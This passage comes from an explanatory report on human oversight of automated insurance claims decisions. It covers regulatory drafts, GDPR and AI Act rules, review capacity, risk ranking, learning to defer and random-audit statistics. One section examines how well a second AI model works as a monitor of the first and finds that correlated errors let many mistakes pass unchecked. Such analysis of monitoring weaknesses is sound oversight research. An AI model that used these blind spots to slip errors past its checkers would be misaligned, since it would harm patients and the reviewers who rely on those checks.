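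A presentation at the commissioners' meeting in August 2026 suggested a similar list of factors. It also included how quickly a system's behaviour can change, for example after a supplier updates it (Mondaq, *NAIC Summer Meeting Sharpens Focus On AI, Data, And Technology Governance*, 2026). An insurer that applied this factor would review more cases after an update, even if the tool had performed well for years.

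The commissioners have also been developing the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, originally called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, which gives state examiners questions to put to insurers. Its four optional sets of questions cover where an insurer uses AI, how it governs that use, its high-risk models and the data behind those models. In the 12-state pilot, some regulators used the questions within a wider examination and others sent them as a separate questionnaire.

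The draft went through several versions in the autumn. The Legal 500 reports that more than 20 organisations, including trade associations and AI suppliers, commented on version 6.0, and that the working group then produced version 7.0. Version 7.0 lists prior authorisation as an example of a use that directly affects consumers. It pairs questions with requests for documents, so examiners do not have to accept an insurer's description of its own human review. The group chose not to add a formal standard for how much evidence is enough.

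Version 7.0 also lets regulators exclude rule-based systems and fixed formulas from their questions, on the grounds that rate filings already provide enough oversight of them. This makes sense for software that sets premiums, but rate filings cover prices and contain little about a fixed rule that rejects claims with a certain combination of codes. A regulator who uses the exclusion too freely could miss the software responsible for many administrative denials.

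The working group planned to present version 7.0 of the supplement for adoption at the autumn meeting. The meeting took place in Dallas from 14 to 17 November 2026 (Dechert, *NAIC Fall Meeting*, 2026), but adoption remains unconfirmed. Insurers should treat version 7.0 as a draft until the association publishes the result. Even after adoption, examiners would decide when to use it, and it would not require insurers to review any particular number of decisions.

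### Attempts to override state AI laws

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 against state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. The order cannot repeal those laws, but the federal government can challenge them in court or try to attach conditions to funding. Levy (2026) reported in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* that six months later, states were increasingly regulating AI while Congress had stalled.

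By late November 2026, Congress had still not settled whether federal law should override state AI rules. Mondaq judged in October that the competing bills were unlikely to advance soon. On 22 November the National Governors Association called for a national framework that would let states keep governing AI in areas they already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. The insurance commissioners also oppose a federal override, since Congress has long left insurance regulation largely to the states.

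For now, insurers have to comply with the state laws unless a court intervenes. A federal court has restricted enforcement of Colorado's law while litigation continues. If Congress did override state AI laws, the effect on human review would depend on the wording of the federal law. California's restrictions on software would be an obvious target. Arizona's law would probably be safer, because it regulates how medical directors deny care and applies whether or not an insurer uses AI.

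### European rules

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A fully automated refusal to pay a large medical bill could qualify, whether the reason was medical or administrative.

Exceptions apply when the automated decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it or when the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. Health data has extra protection, so an insurer generally needs explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest before using it in a fully automated decision.

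Germany has used this flexibility to create an asymmetry like the American one. Section 37 of its data protection act lets insurers automate a decision about a claim if they grant the customer's request. They can also automate decisions that apply binding fee rules for medical treatment, but if they do not pay in full, the customer has a right to human intervention.

European data protection authorities advise that human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers the relevant data, so having someone click "accept" is not enough. The EU's Court of Justice considered who makes an automated decision in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score for a loan applicant, whom the bank then refused. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and that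 the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Had the court accepted SCHUFA's argument, perhaps neither company would have had to explain the decision properly.

The case involved two companies, so it does not directly settle what happens when an insurer's own software proposes a refusal and its examiner confirms it. But by the same reasoning, a court may conclude that the software is making the decisions if examiners accept nearly every proposal. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so anyone designing a review should check the current text.

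The EU's AI Act has a more detailed rule on human oversight, but it covers little of an insurer's claims work. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand a system's limits, resist automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking), and override or stop the system. Oversight must match the risk and the system's degree of autonomy. The article doesn't set a general share of decisions that people must review, although it requires two people to verify certain biometric identifications.

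The high-risk list includes risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, but not claims handling or car and home insurance. A private insurer's software for paying or refusing medical bills therefore generally falls outside Article 14, but software that public authorities use to decide on benefits, including health services, can fall within it. The EU has postponed the duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028.

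The EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, wants clearer rules for the sector. In an April 2026 letter described in Dillon Eustace's *Insurance Quarterly Legal and Regulatory Update* (2026), EIOPA warned that the AI Act could overlap with existing insurance law and that different authorities might supervise insurers inconsistently. Insurance law already applies to claims software, and EIOPA's guidance on it also favours controls in proportion to risk.

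### What remains of 720 reviews

Suppose the invented department's software proposes 500 medical denials a day, all of them subject to a law like California's. Those denials take up 500 of the department's 720 reviews. The remaining 220 reviews can cover only 2.3 percent of the other 9,500 decisions. Overall coverage is still 7.2 percent, but that figure now combines full coverage of medical denials with very low coverage of everything else.

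Reviewing 500 denials a day takes 14 reviewers at 36 each, and all 14 must have the necessary licences and clinical knowledge. If only 10 of the 20 reviewers qualify, they can review 360, and the department cannot lawfully issue the other 140 denials that day. It has to approve those requests, hold them for review within the legal deadline or hire more clinicians. Arizona's law would be stricter, because each reviewer would have to be a medical director. The state's existing rule refers to "a medical director", which suggests that an insurer can have several, but 14 would be expensive.

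Small changes in the mandatory work have a large effect on the rest. If medical denials rise by 10 percent, to 550, the number of reviews left for other decisions falls by 23 percent, to 170. If a proper review of a medical denial takes 14.4 minutes instead of 10, the 500 denials use all the available time. The department could keep time for other decisions by rushing the mandatory reviews. This might still comply with a law that sets no minimum time, but the rushed reviews would no longer be full reviews.

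When the department is busy, managers are likely to cut the 220 other reviews first, since skipping them breaks no specific rule and causes no immediate complaint. It would be safer to reserve some reviewer time for them and to record any day when mandatory reviews use up that time.

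## Selecting the other decisions that a person should see

After the 500 mandatory reviews of medical denials, the invented department has 220 reviews a day left for its other 9,500 decisions. It reserves 50 of those reviews for a random audit to test its flags. It uses the other 170 to check the decisions that look most worth checking, or 1.8 percent of the 9,500.

### Fixed rules, confidence and anomaly scores

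The simplest way to choose is a fixed rule. The department might send a person every claim above $10,000, every claim for a spinal implant and every claim from a clinic that joined the insurer's network in the past 90 days. Staff can write such rules quickly and explain them to a regulator, and the rules work well for risks the department already understands. They miss mistakes that nobody anticipated and errors in claims just below a limit. A clinic that learns about the $10,000 limit can also split a large bill into two claims.

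Fixed rules don't adjust to the number of cases reviewers can read. If 400 claims a day match the rules and reviewers can read only 170, the department has to choose among them, and the rules don't rank them. Raising the limit from $10,000 to $15,000 might reduce the matches to 170, but the claims this excluded would be no safer than before.

Another option is to select decisions by the model's confidence, since many models produce a probability along with each answer. If the software puts the probability that a claim is payable at 0.98, it pays. At 0.55, its answer is little better than a guess, and a person can decide instead. The department can review every decision with confidence below a threshold such as 0.9, or start with the least certain and work up until its reviewers run out of time. Either way, the probabilities need to be well calibrated, meaning that about 90 of every 100 decisions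 made at 0.9 confidence are right.

Selecting low-confidence decisions for review is a good way to find borderline cases, but some of these are no easier for a person to decide. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) traces the method to work by C. K. Chow in 1970 and describes this criticism. If the file lacks the deciding fact, a reviewer may do no better than the software, and could have spent the same ten minutes on a case where a person would have noticed the mistake.

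An anomaly score measures how much a case differs from others, for example when a clinic bills for 40 knee scans a week and similar clinics bill for 10. It needs no record of past errors, so it can detect new billing patterns. But patients with rare diseases also have unusual claims, and if a high score delays payment, these patients and their clinics will wait more often than others. Anomaly scores are also poor at finding mistakes the software makes often. If the software misreads the same billing code on 300 claims a day, those claims look normal because there are so many of them.

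### Ranking by expected loss

These methods can all help estimate how likely an error is, but the department also needs to consider how much harm the error would do. The expected loss is the chance of an error multiplied by that harm. The figures in this table are invented.

| Decision | Chance of error | Cost of an error | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment of a laboratory bill | 20% | $100 | $20 |
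| Administrative denial of a clinic's bill | 4% | $3,000 | $120 |
| Payment for a hospital stay | 1% | $20,000 | $200 |

The laboratory bill is by far the most likely to be wrong, but the hospital stay ranks first because its expected loss is highest. Each day the department ranks its decisions by expected loss and reviews the top 170. The cut-off therefore changes with the day's claims, but the number of reviews stays within capacity.

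If the insurer counts only its own losses, the denial in the table gets a score of zero and no reviewer will see it. The cost of an error can also differ from the size of the claim. A wrong code on a $20,000 hospital bill might change the payment by only $500, which would reduce the score from 200 to 5.

A more exact ranking would also consider how likely a reviewer is to correct the error and how long the review takes. The value of a minute of review is then p × c × r / t, where p is the chance of error, c its cost, r the chance that the reviewer corrects it and t the review time in minutes. Suppose r is 80 percent for two cases. Reviewing the first, which has an expected loss (p × c) of $200 and takes 10 minutes, is worth $16 a minute. Reviewing the second, which has an expected loss of $400 and takes 40 minutes, is worth $8 a minute, although ranking by expected loss alone would put it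 first.

Managers can also use the ranking to judge whether a twenty-first reviewer would be worth $360 a day. If the next 36 cases on the list each have an expected loss of about $60 and reviewers correct 80 percent of errors, that reviewer would prevent about $1,700 of harm a day.

Small probabilities are the weakest part of the calculation. A 1 percent chance of error is hard to tell from a 0.1 percent chance, but for a $20,000 claim the difference changes the score from 200 to 20. Large claims with poorly estimated risks can therefore fill the list.

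Ranking cases one at a time also undervalues what reviewers can learn from small ones. If 500 laboratory bills a day each have an expected loss of $20, the total expected loss is $10,000 a day, yet perhaps none of the bills will rank in the top 170. If a misread code causes most of these errors, reviewing a few bills could be enough to find and fix it. The department should therefore rank individual cases and also group similar decisions to compare the groups' total expected losses.

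### A test of ranking on hiring decisions

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, reports that reviewing the top-ranked 5 percent of decisions found 55 percent of the candidates whom the software had harmed, compared with 6 percent for a random selection of the same size.

For this result, Barach used US census records rather than job applications. Barach trained a standard statistical model to predict who earned more than $50,000, and treated a positive prediction as advancing a candidate to the next stage. Barach then scored each person twice, once with their actual data and once with their sex, race and age group changed to those of an advantaged group. Education, working hours and type of employer stayed the same. A candidate counted as harmed if the model rejected them with their actual data but advanced them after the change. About 130 of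 the 14,653 people in the test set, or 0.9 percent, met this definition.

The ranking sorted candidates by how much their score changed. The same re-scoring defined harm and selected the cases, so no reviewer had to recognise anything. Software could have used this definition to list all the harmed candidates, who accounted for less than 1 percent of decisions. Only 55 percent of them appeared in the top 5 percent of the ranking, probably because it ignored whether the score rose or fell, so candidates who had benefited from their sex, race or age could also rank near the top.

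Reviewing the top-ranked 1 percent of decisions was enough to find half of the harmed candidates, but finding 80 percent of them required reviewing 34 percent of decisions, and finding 90 percent required reviewing 54 percent. A simpler method, ranking decisions by how close they were to the cut-off score, resembles a low-confidence flag. It was also fairly good at finding decisions that the replacement changed in either direction, placing a changed decision above an unchanged one 88 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for Barach's method.

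The definition of harm also leaves out some unfair decisions, because education and working hours are related to sex and race. When Barach corrected every flagged decision, women's rate of advancement rose from 8 to 45 percent of men's, still well below the 80 percent that US regulators use as a rule of thumb for detecting discrimination.

A ranking should beat random selection elsewhere if its score is related to the errors that reviewers are looking for, but there is no reason to expect the same 55 percent. Barach, who trained the audited model, also warns that the effect sizes will not carry over to a real hiring system. An insurer could use the method to test whether its software treats otherwise identical claims differently by age or sex, but the method would not find claims where the software misread the medical record. To measure how much a ranking improves on random selection for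 those errors, the insurer would need reviewers to judge a mix of top-ranked and randomly drawn claims without knowing which were which.

### Confident errors and unfamiliar cases

Flagging low-confidence decisions misses some errors even when the model's probabilities are accurate. Among 1,000 claims that the model decides with 99 percent confidence, about 10 will be wrong, and a rule that flags only decisions below 90 percent confidence will catch none of them.

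The problem is worse when the probabilities are too high, which can happen when the software lacks an important fact. Suppose the summary of a patient's record leaves out an earlier operation on the same knee. The remaining facts describe a simple case, so the software decides it with high confidence. An anomaly score will not flag the case either, because the summary looks like thousands of others.

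Unfamiliar cases can cause the same kind of error. A model trained on last year's claims has to choose among the answers it learned, and may give a new treatment a 97 percent probability of being payable because its code resembles an old one. An anomaly score can flag the claim if the new feature appears in the data, but not if only the insurer's coverage policy has changed. Leitão and colleagues point out that fraudsters may change their methods in response to a fraud detection system, which can also create unfamiliar cases.

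Flags can also miss the same errors year after year. Suppose reviewers have never opened a physiotherapy claim for less than $500. If the department trains an error model on past reviews, the model will have no known errors among these claims to learn from. It may then rate them as low risk, and the next year's flags will pass over them again. This is the selective labels problem, in which an organisation knows the right answer only for cases someone chose to examine. The random audit helps because it gives the model some examples that were not selected by earlier flags.

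### Checking one model with another

A department can also have a second model decide each claim and send a person the cases where the two models disagree. This costs much less than a human review and can catch a confident error if the second model detects something that the first one missed. It can't catch a mistake that both models make. Even models from different companies can share mistakes if they were trained on similar text or work from the same incomplete summary of a claim.

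In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models and found a large overlap in their errors. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors.

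Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. They then simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had chosen independently, only 0.3 percent would have got none.

Newer models also tend to err on the same cases. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two AI responses in 400 pairs with known answers. The models come from three different companies and were 91 to 93 percent accurate. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always erred on the same pairs.

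This correlation makes a second model much less useful as a check on the first. If two models each make errors on 8 percent of cases and their errors are independent, the second will repeat 8 percent of the first one's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.56, it will repeat 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92, or about 60 percent of them. Comparing the two models would then reveal only about 40 percent of the first one's errors.

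Adding models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The nine models' votes contained about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. All nine agreed on 319 questions and were wrong about 29 of them. Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so some of these 29 errors may reflect ambiguous sentences.

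Legal questions are closer to the work of applying an insurer's coverage rules. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3 percent accurate, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. But at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, so a person reading the individual answers would have seen a correct one in about nine tenths of the cases where the majority failed. Sending cases where models disagree to a person is therefore more useful than letting software settle them by vote. However, 15 models will also disagree about many cases that the majority gets right.

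A second model, even a very different one, may fail on the same cases that a low-confidence flag misses. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of model built for judging, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of that model's confident errors.

Hossain and colleagues found that the leading models' errors overlapped much less with those of smaller open models, with an average correlation of 0.07. However, the smaller models were only about 66 percent accurate. If these rates applied to the department, a small model would disagree with the main software on more than 3,000 of the 9,500 daily claims, and most of those disagreements would be the small model's mistakes.

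*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports more encouraging results from leading models that checked AI agents' work against detailed criteria. The errors of three models from different companies overlapped by only 16 percent on research tasks and 21 percent on coding tasks, partly because some models were stricter than others. The overlap evidently depends on the task, so an insurer cannot rely on a figure from another field.

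In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that one model had written. Two separate reviews by that model found 42.7 percent of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a different leading model raised this to 56.7 percent, which still left more than 40 percent undetected. Two reviews by the different model did about as well, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. A cheaper model from another company brought no improvement over same-model review. The study has a single author and incomplete records for some of the same-model reviews.

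A department that uses a second model to check the first should measure how often the checker accepts the first model's errors, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends. The checker's overall accuracy can hide a high rate of missed errors. If 30 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, and the checker accepts all the correct ones and 27 of the wrong ones, it is right 97.3 percent of the time but misses 90 percent of the errors. The paper also recommends giving the checker evidence that the first model did not use. For a claim, this could be the original medical record instead of a summary, or a fresh copy of the coverage policy.

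People may provide a more independent check than another model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies. It cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of human forecasters. A reviewer who sees the software's answer first may lose some of that independence.

### Learning to defer

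The methods so far select cases for human review without considering which person will get them. In learning to defer, a system learns from past decisions when a person is more likely to be right than the software, and passes on the cases where handing over should help. David Madras and colleagues introduced the approach in 2018. In simplified form, their system minimises this cost, added up over all cases:

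(1 − s) × M + s × (H + d)

Here, s is 1 if the person decides and 0 if the software does, M and H are the losses from the software's and the person's errors, and d is a fixed penalty for using the person. The system hands a case to the person when the expected value of H + d is smaller than that of M. A very uncertain case can therefore stay with the software if the person would probably get it wrong too.

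Later versions chose among several people but still picked the best decision-maker for each case separately. A reviewer who was better than everyone else on every claim would therefore receive every claim. The charge d makes handing over less attractive, but it does not limit how many cases a person receives in a day. According to Leitão and colleagues, ignoring workload may be acceptable when an organisation can hire people freely for individual tasks, but it does not work for a fixed team. In a fixed team, the best reviewer should get the cases that colleagues are most likely to get wrong.

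Early methods also needed a lot of data. To compare several people, the system needed each person's decision on every training case. If all 20 reviewers in the invented department had to read the same claims, the team would cover 36 different claims a day instead of 720. In some versions, the software and the routing system were trained together, and the software could learn too little about the cases that would normally go to people. It would then perform badly if it had to decide those cases because reviewers were ill or on holiday.

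Researchers at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, and their colleagues designed a method that takes workload into account. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, tested it on applications to open bank accounts. The method works in three steps:

1. One model estimates the probability that an application is fraudulent.
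2. Another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly, using past cases that only one analyst needs to have reviewed.
3. An optimisation program assigns a whole batch of applications at once, aiming for the most correct decisions without exceeding anyone's limit.

The applications were synthetic, based on anonymised real ones, and the human analysts were simulated. The researchers produced each analyst's decision by taking the right answer and reversing it with a probability that depended on the application and the fraud model's score. A separate alert model first flagged applications for a closer look. Each of the nine analysts decided about a tenth of the flagged applications, and so did the software, although real software could have handled many more.

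The researchers tested two alert rates and three weights for rejecting an honest applicant, with 25 variations of each combination. The table shows the average weighted total of errors per 100 cases, where one missed fraud counts as 1. The earlier method also predicts who will be right, but it assigns cases one by one and moves to the next-best person when someone can't take more cases.

| Alert rate | Cost of a wrong rejection | Software alone | Random assignment | Earlier method | New method |
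|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.011 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Low | 0.057 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| Low | 0.285 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| High | 0.011 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| High | 0.057 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| High | 0.285 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

Alves and colleagues report an average cost reduction of 8.4 percent, which is close to the new method's advantage over the earlier method in the table. In the first scenario, the new method was no better than random assignment. When wrong rejections had the lowest cost, the estimates of which analysts would be right were worse than chance at both alert rates.

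An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023), had a less favourable result. It used a team of 50 simulated analysts and 300 test scenarios that varied their workloads, absences and types. The simplest method rejected the applications with the highest fraud scores, gave the next ones to randomly chosen analysts until they reached capacity, and accepted the rest. With a mixed team, this produced total costs of 746 to 768, compared with 765 to 790 for methods that predicted each analyst's errors and 918 for software alone. Most of the benefit for the mixed team thus came from having people examine suitable cases, and matching each case to a particular analyst added nothing. The predictive methods did better with some teams whose behaviour was easier to model.

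Real reviewers get tired, learn from colleagues and change how they work, so their errors may be harder to predict than simulated ones. The 2024 experiment also used about 2,900 past decisions per analyst. A reviewer in the invented department would need about 80 working days to make that many, and someone would still have to work out which of them were correct. Both experiments used alerts that software had already raised, so they do not show how to find fraud among the other applications.

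Learning to defer can also make good reviewers look bad. If the system gives the best reviewer the hardest cases, that person's error rate may rise above a colleague's. The 2024 paper suggests occasionally giving every reviewer randomly selected cases, so that managers can compare reviewers fairly and the system can detect changes in their performance.

For now, the invented department would gain more from ranking its claims well than from predicting each reviewer's mistakes. It can still use simple matching, such as sending claims for heart operations to a reviewer with cardiology training, as long as that reviewer's queue does not get too long.

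### How US insurers route requests

Large US insurers say they use AI to speed up prior authorisation decisions and that people are responsible for denials. UnitedHealth Group's chief financial officer, Wayne DeVeydt, told reporters in July 2026 that AI does not determine whether care is approved or denied, according to TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*. Cigna and Aetna have also said they never use AI to deny care.

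Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners, a company that manages billing for hospitals and doctors, accepts that these statements are technically true. But she argues that the software "determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway" by approving the requests that look low-risk and sending the rest to clinicians. Her concern is that the software controls which requests clinicians see and what condition the files are in when they arrive. She says she is not accusing the clinicians of bias. Her company works on the side of hospitals and doctors in payment disputes, so it has an interest in this criticism.

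Both accounts can be true. Suppose an insurer's software approves 800 of 1,000 requests and sends the other 200 to clinicians, who refuse 70. The insurer then tightens the threshold for approval, so the software approves only 600. If clinicians refuse 10 percent of the additional 200 requests they now see, total refusals rise from 70 to 90. Clinicians made all 90 refusals, but the tighter threshold caused the increase. Whether patients are worse off depends on how many of the 20 additional refusals were correct.

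Doctors' offices usually don't know what the software looks for. They can add more clinical detail in the hope of an automatic approval, but Sutter says this does not always work and that the criteria can change. Insurers often treat the criteria as proprietary. They have a legitimate reason to keep some details private, since a clinic that knew the exact threshold could write its requests to fit, but that reason does not apply to results. Sutter wants insurers to publish approval, denial and overturn rates for each type of service, separately for requests that went to a clinician and those that did not.

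These figures would be useful, but they would not show whether routing itself makes clinicians more likely to refuse requests, because the requests that reach them are supposed to be harder. An insurer could test this by giving two groups of clinicians the same requests, including some that the software would have approved. Only one group would know how the software had sorted the requests. If that group refused more of the requests marked for review, the routing would be influencing clinicians' decisions.

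## Sampling at random from the decisions nobody selected

Of the invented department's 10,000 daily decisions, 9,330 are neither subject to mandatory review nor flagged, and they take effect without anyone looking at them. The department draws its remaining 50 reviews at random from these. It can leave flagged claims out of the draw because people review all of them.

Only a random sample can show how often the unflagged decisions are wrong. Suppose reviewers find 34 errors a day among the 170 flagged claims. Those 34 could be nearly all of the software's errors or a small part of them, and the department couldn't tell which from complaints or from reviewing more flagged claims. The share of errors in a random sample differs from the share among all unflagged decisions only by chance, and the department can calculate how large that difference is likely to be.

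A computer should pick the claims at random, and reviewers should not be able to swap a thick file for a thin one. If a medical record is missing, the auditor should record the claim as unresolved instead of replacing it with another claim, since claims with missing records may be the ones most often wrong. The calculations below assume that reviewers judge every audited claim correctly, although in practice they miss some errors.

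### What 50 audits a day can show

Suppose the first day's 50 audits turn up no errors. If a share p of the unflagged decisions is wrong, the chance that one randomly drawn decision is right is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all right is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible after a clean sample, the department looks for the rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5 percent of the time:

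(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 50 this gives 5.8 percent. A day of audits that finds no errors is therefore compatible with about 540 wrong decisions among the 9,330. A good shortcut is 3/n, which gives 6 percent here. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

Samples also often contain no errors when the software is making many mistakes. If 1 percent of unflagged decisions are wrong, or 93 a day, a daily sample of 50 will contain no errors on about three days in five. A manager who looks at each day separately will see mostly good results and an occasional alarming one, and will learn little from either.

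The department should pool its results. Over 20 working days it completes 1,000 audits. If 10 of those decisions are wrong, the estimated error rate is 1 percent, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 percent. That means roughly 45 to 170 wrong decisions a day, a wide range but still precise enough for planning.

With this estimate, the department can also judge its flags. If 93 errors a day escape them and 34 do not, the flags select 27 percent of all errors. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a paper on choosing which answers from AI models to review, states the general relationship:

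error rate among unreviewed cases = overall error rate × (1 − share of errors selected) / (1 − share of cases reviewed)

Once the department knows the overall error rate and how many cases it reviews, it can calculate either of the other two figures from the other. A vendor that advertises both "catches more errors" and "leaves fewer errors behind" is claiming the same improvement twice. The 27 percent is also uncertain because it depends on the uncertain figure of 93 escaping errors a day. The flags would be selecting 43 percent of all errors if 45 escaped each day, but only 17 percent if 170 did.

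Random audits remain poor at finding rare errors. If a mistake affects one claim in 10,000, the chance of finding it at least once in 1,000 audits is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or 9.5 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of finding it, the department would need about 30,000 audits, which would take 600 working days, or more than two years. If an error that could take so long to find could also make a patient miss a transplant, the department needs a rule aimed at that error.

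### Why a fixed percentage is the wrong target

A rule to audit 1 percent of decisions is easy to write and check, but it produces far too few audits in a small operation and more than necessary in a large one. The table shows what the rule would achieve if auditors found no errors.

| Decisions in the period | Audits at 1 percent | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50 | 5.8% |
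| 186,600 (the department's 20 days) | 1,866 | 0.16% |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 0.003% |

The margin of error for an estimated rate is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n is the number of decisions audited. The formula omits the total number of decisions because correcting for it matters only when the sample is a sizeable part of the whole. For 1,000 audits out of 186,600 decisions, the correction narrows the margin by less than 0.3 percent of its width.

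The department would do better to start from the precision it needs and solve for n. For a margin of m, n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m². If the department expects an error rate of about 1 percent and wants to know it to within half a percentage point, it needs about 1,520 audits, or 30 working days at its present pace. Halving the margin takes four times as many, about 6,090 audits or 122 working days.

An organization that only wants to show that its error rate is below some limit can use the formula for clean samples in reverse. It needs 299 audits without an error to support a claim of "below 1 percent" and 2,995 to support "below 0.1 percent". If errors turn up, it needs more.

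The US government audits Medicare claims this way. CMS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)* describes an annual review of a stratified random sample of traditional Medicare claims, which estimates how much of the spending broke the programme's coverage, coding or payment rules. AAPC, a professional body for medical coders, quoted the agency's announcement that it would cut the annual sample from 50,000 to 37,500 claims starting with the 2025 results. CMS's *Improper Payment Rates and Additional Data* reports that the smaller sample produced an estimated improper payment rate of 6.55 percent on $440 billion of spending, with a confidence interval of 5.9 to 7.2 percent.

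The previous year's interval was 7.2 to 8.1 percent. Cutting a sample by a quarter should widen the interval by about 15 percent, but this one widened by more than 40 percent, so something else must have contributed. Rates measured in money are harder to estimate precisely than rates measured in claims, because a few very expensive claims can change the result.

From 1996 to 2002, government inspectors ran an earlier version of the audit using about 6,000 claims a year. According to CMS, that sample could not produce separate rates by contractor, type of service or type of provider, and the agency enlarged it when it took over the audit in 2003. A sample large enough to estimate the overall rate can be too small to estimate the rate for any one group, so an insurer has to decide which groups it wants to measure before it draws the sample.

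### Dividing the audits among strata

A stratum is a group of similar decisions that auditors sample separately. The department's 9,330 unflagged decisions divide naturally into two strata. On a typical day, the software pays 8,400 claims in full and gets 0.5 percent of them wrong, or 42 payments. It also issues 930 administrative denials or reductions and gets 5 percent of them wrong, or about 47. The department doesn't know these error rates yet and will learn them from the audit.

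If the department samples all unflagged decisions together, about 900 of every 1,000 audits will be of claims paid in full and only about 100 of denials, because there are more paid claims. At a 5 percent error rate, those 100 denials should contain about 5 errors, which gives a confidence interval of roughly 2 to 11 percent. The department would learn much more about its wrong payments than about its wrong denials, which are the errors that hurt patients and clinics.

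Jerzy Neyman worked out a better division in 1934. The estimate of the overall error rate is most precise when each stratum gets audits in proportion to its size multiplied by its standard deviation, which for an error rate p is √(p(1 − p)). That product is 8,400 × 0.0705, or 592, for paid claims and 930 × 0.218, or 203, for denials. Denials account for 203 of the total of 795, so they get about 255 of the 1,000 audits and paid claims get about 745.

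The table compares this with a proportional division and an equal one. The margins are approximate 95 percent margins in percentage points.

| Division of 1,000 audits | Paid / denied | Margin, paid claims | Margin, denials | Margin, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 900 / 100 | 0.46 | 4.3 | 0.59 |
| By size and variability | 745 / 255 | 0.51 | 2.7 | 0.53 |
| Equal | 500 / 500 | 0.62 | 1.9 | 0.59 |

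Moving 155 audits to the denials reduces the margin of error for denials by more than a third and widens the margin for paid claims by about a tenth. It also makes the overall estimate more precise. Without strata, the department would need about 1,290 audits to match that precision.

An equal division is best for the denials and no worse overall than the proportional one. A department that cares mainly about wrong denials could reasonably choose it, since Neyman's formula gives equal weight to a wrong $80 payment and a wrong $3,000 denial. The department could also split the denials into smaller strata, such as coding disputes and missing paperwork, but it would learn little about any of them from 255 audits spread over ten strata.

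When the strata have different sampling rates, auditors cannot calculate the overall error rate by just adding up the errors. Suppose they find 4 errors among the 745 paid claims and 13 among the 255 denials. That is 1.7 percent of the sample, but denials are heavily overrepresented in it. Over 20 days, each audited paid claim represents about 225 claims and each audited denial about 73. The weighted total is about 1,850 wrong decisions out of 186,600, or 1.0 percent. To calculate these weights, the department must record each claim's probability of selection.

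The formula requires the error rates that the audit is supposed to measure. The department can start by dividing audits proportionally or equally among the strata for a month, then estimate rough error rates and adjust the division. It should never stop auditing a stratum just because the first month's audits found no errors, since 100 audits without an error are still consistent with an error rate of 3 percent.

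Making denials a separate stratum also ensures that some are reviewed, even though the insurer has no financial reason to check them. An insurer that samples only payments cannot estimate how often it wrongly denies claims, however many payments it audits. CMS (2026) instructs its auditors to test whether claims were "paid or denied properly", and federal inspectors have drawn separate random samples of denials by Medicare Advantage plans.

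### Adding machine labels to human ones

A second AI model could check all 186,600 decisions in the 20-day period for much less than 1,000 human audits cost. On its own, its error count would be unreliable, because the model makes mistakes of its own. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to combine many machine labels with a few human ones. Their estimate of an average is:

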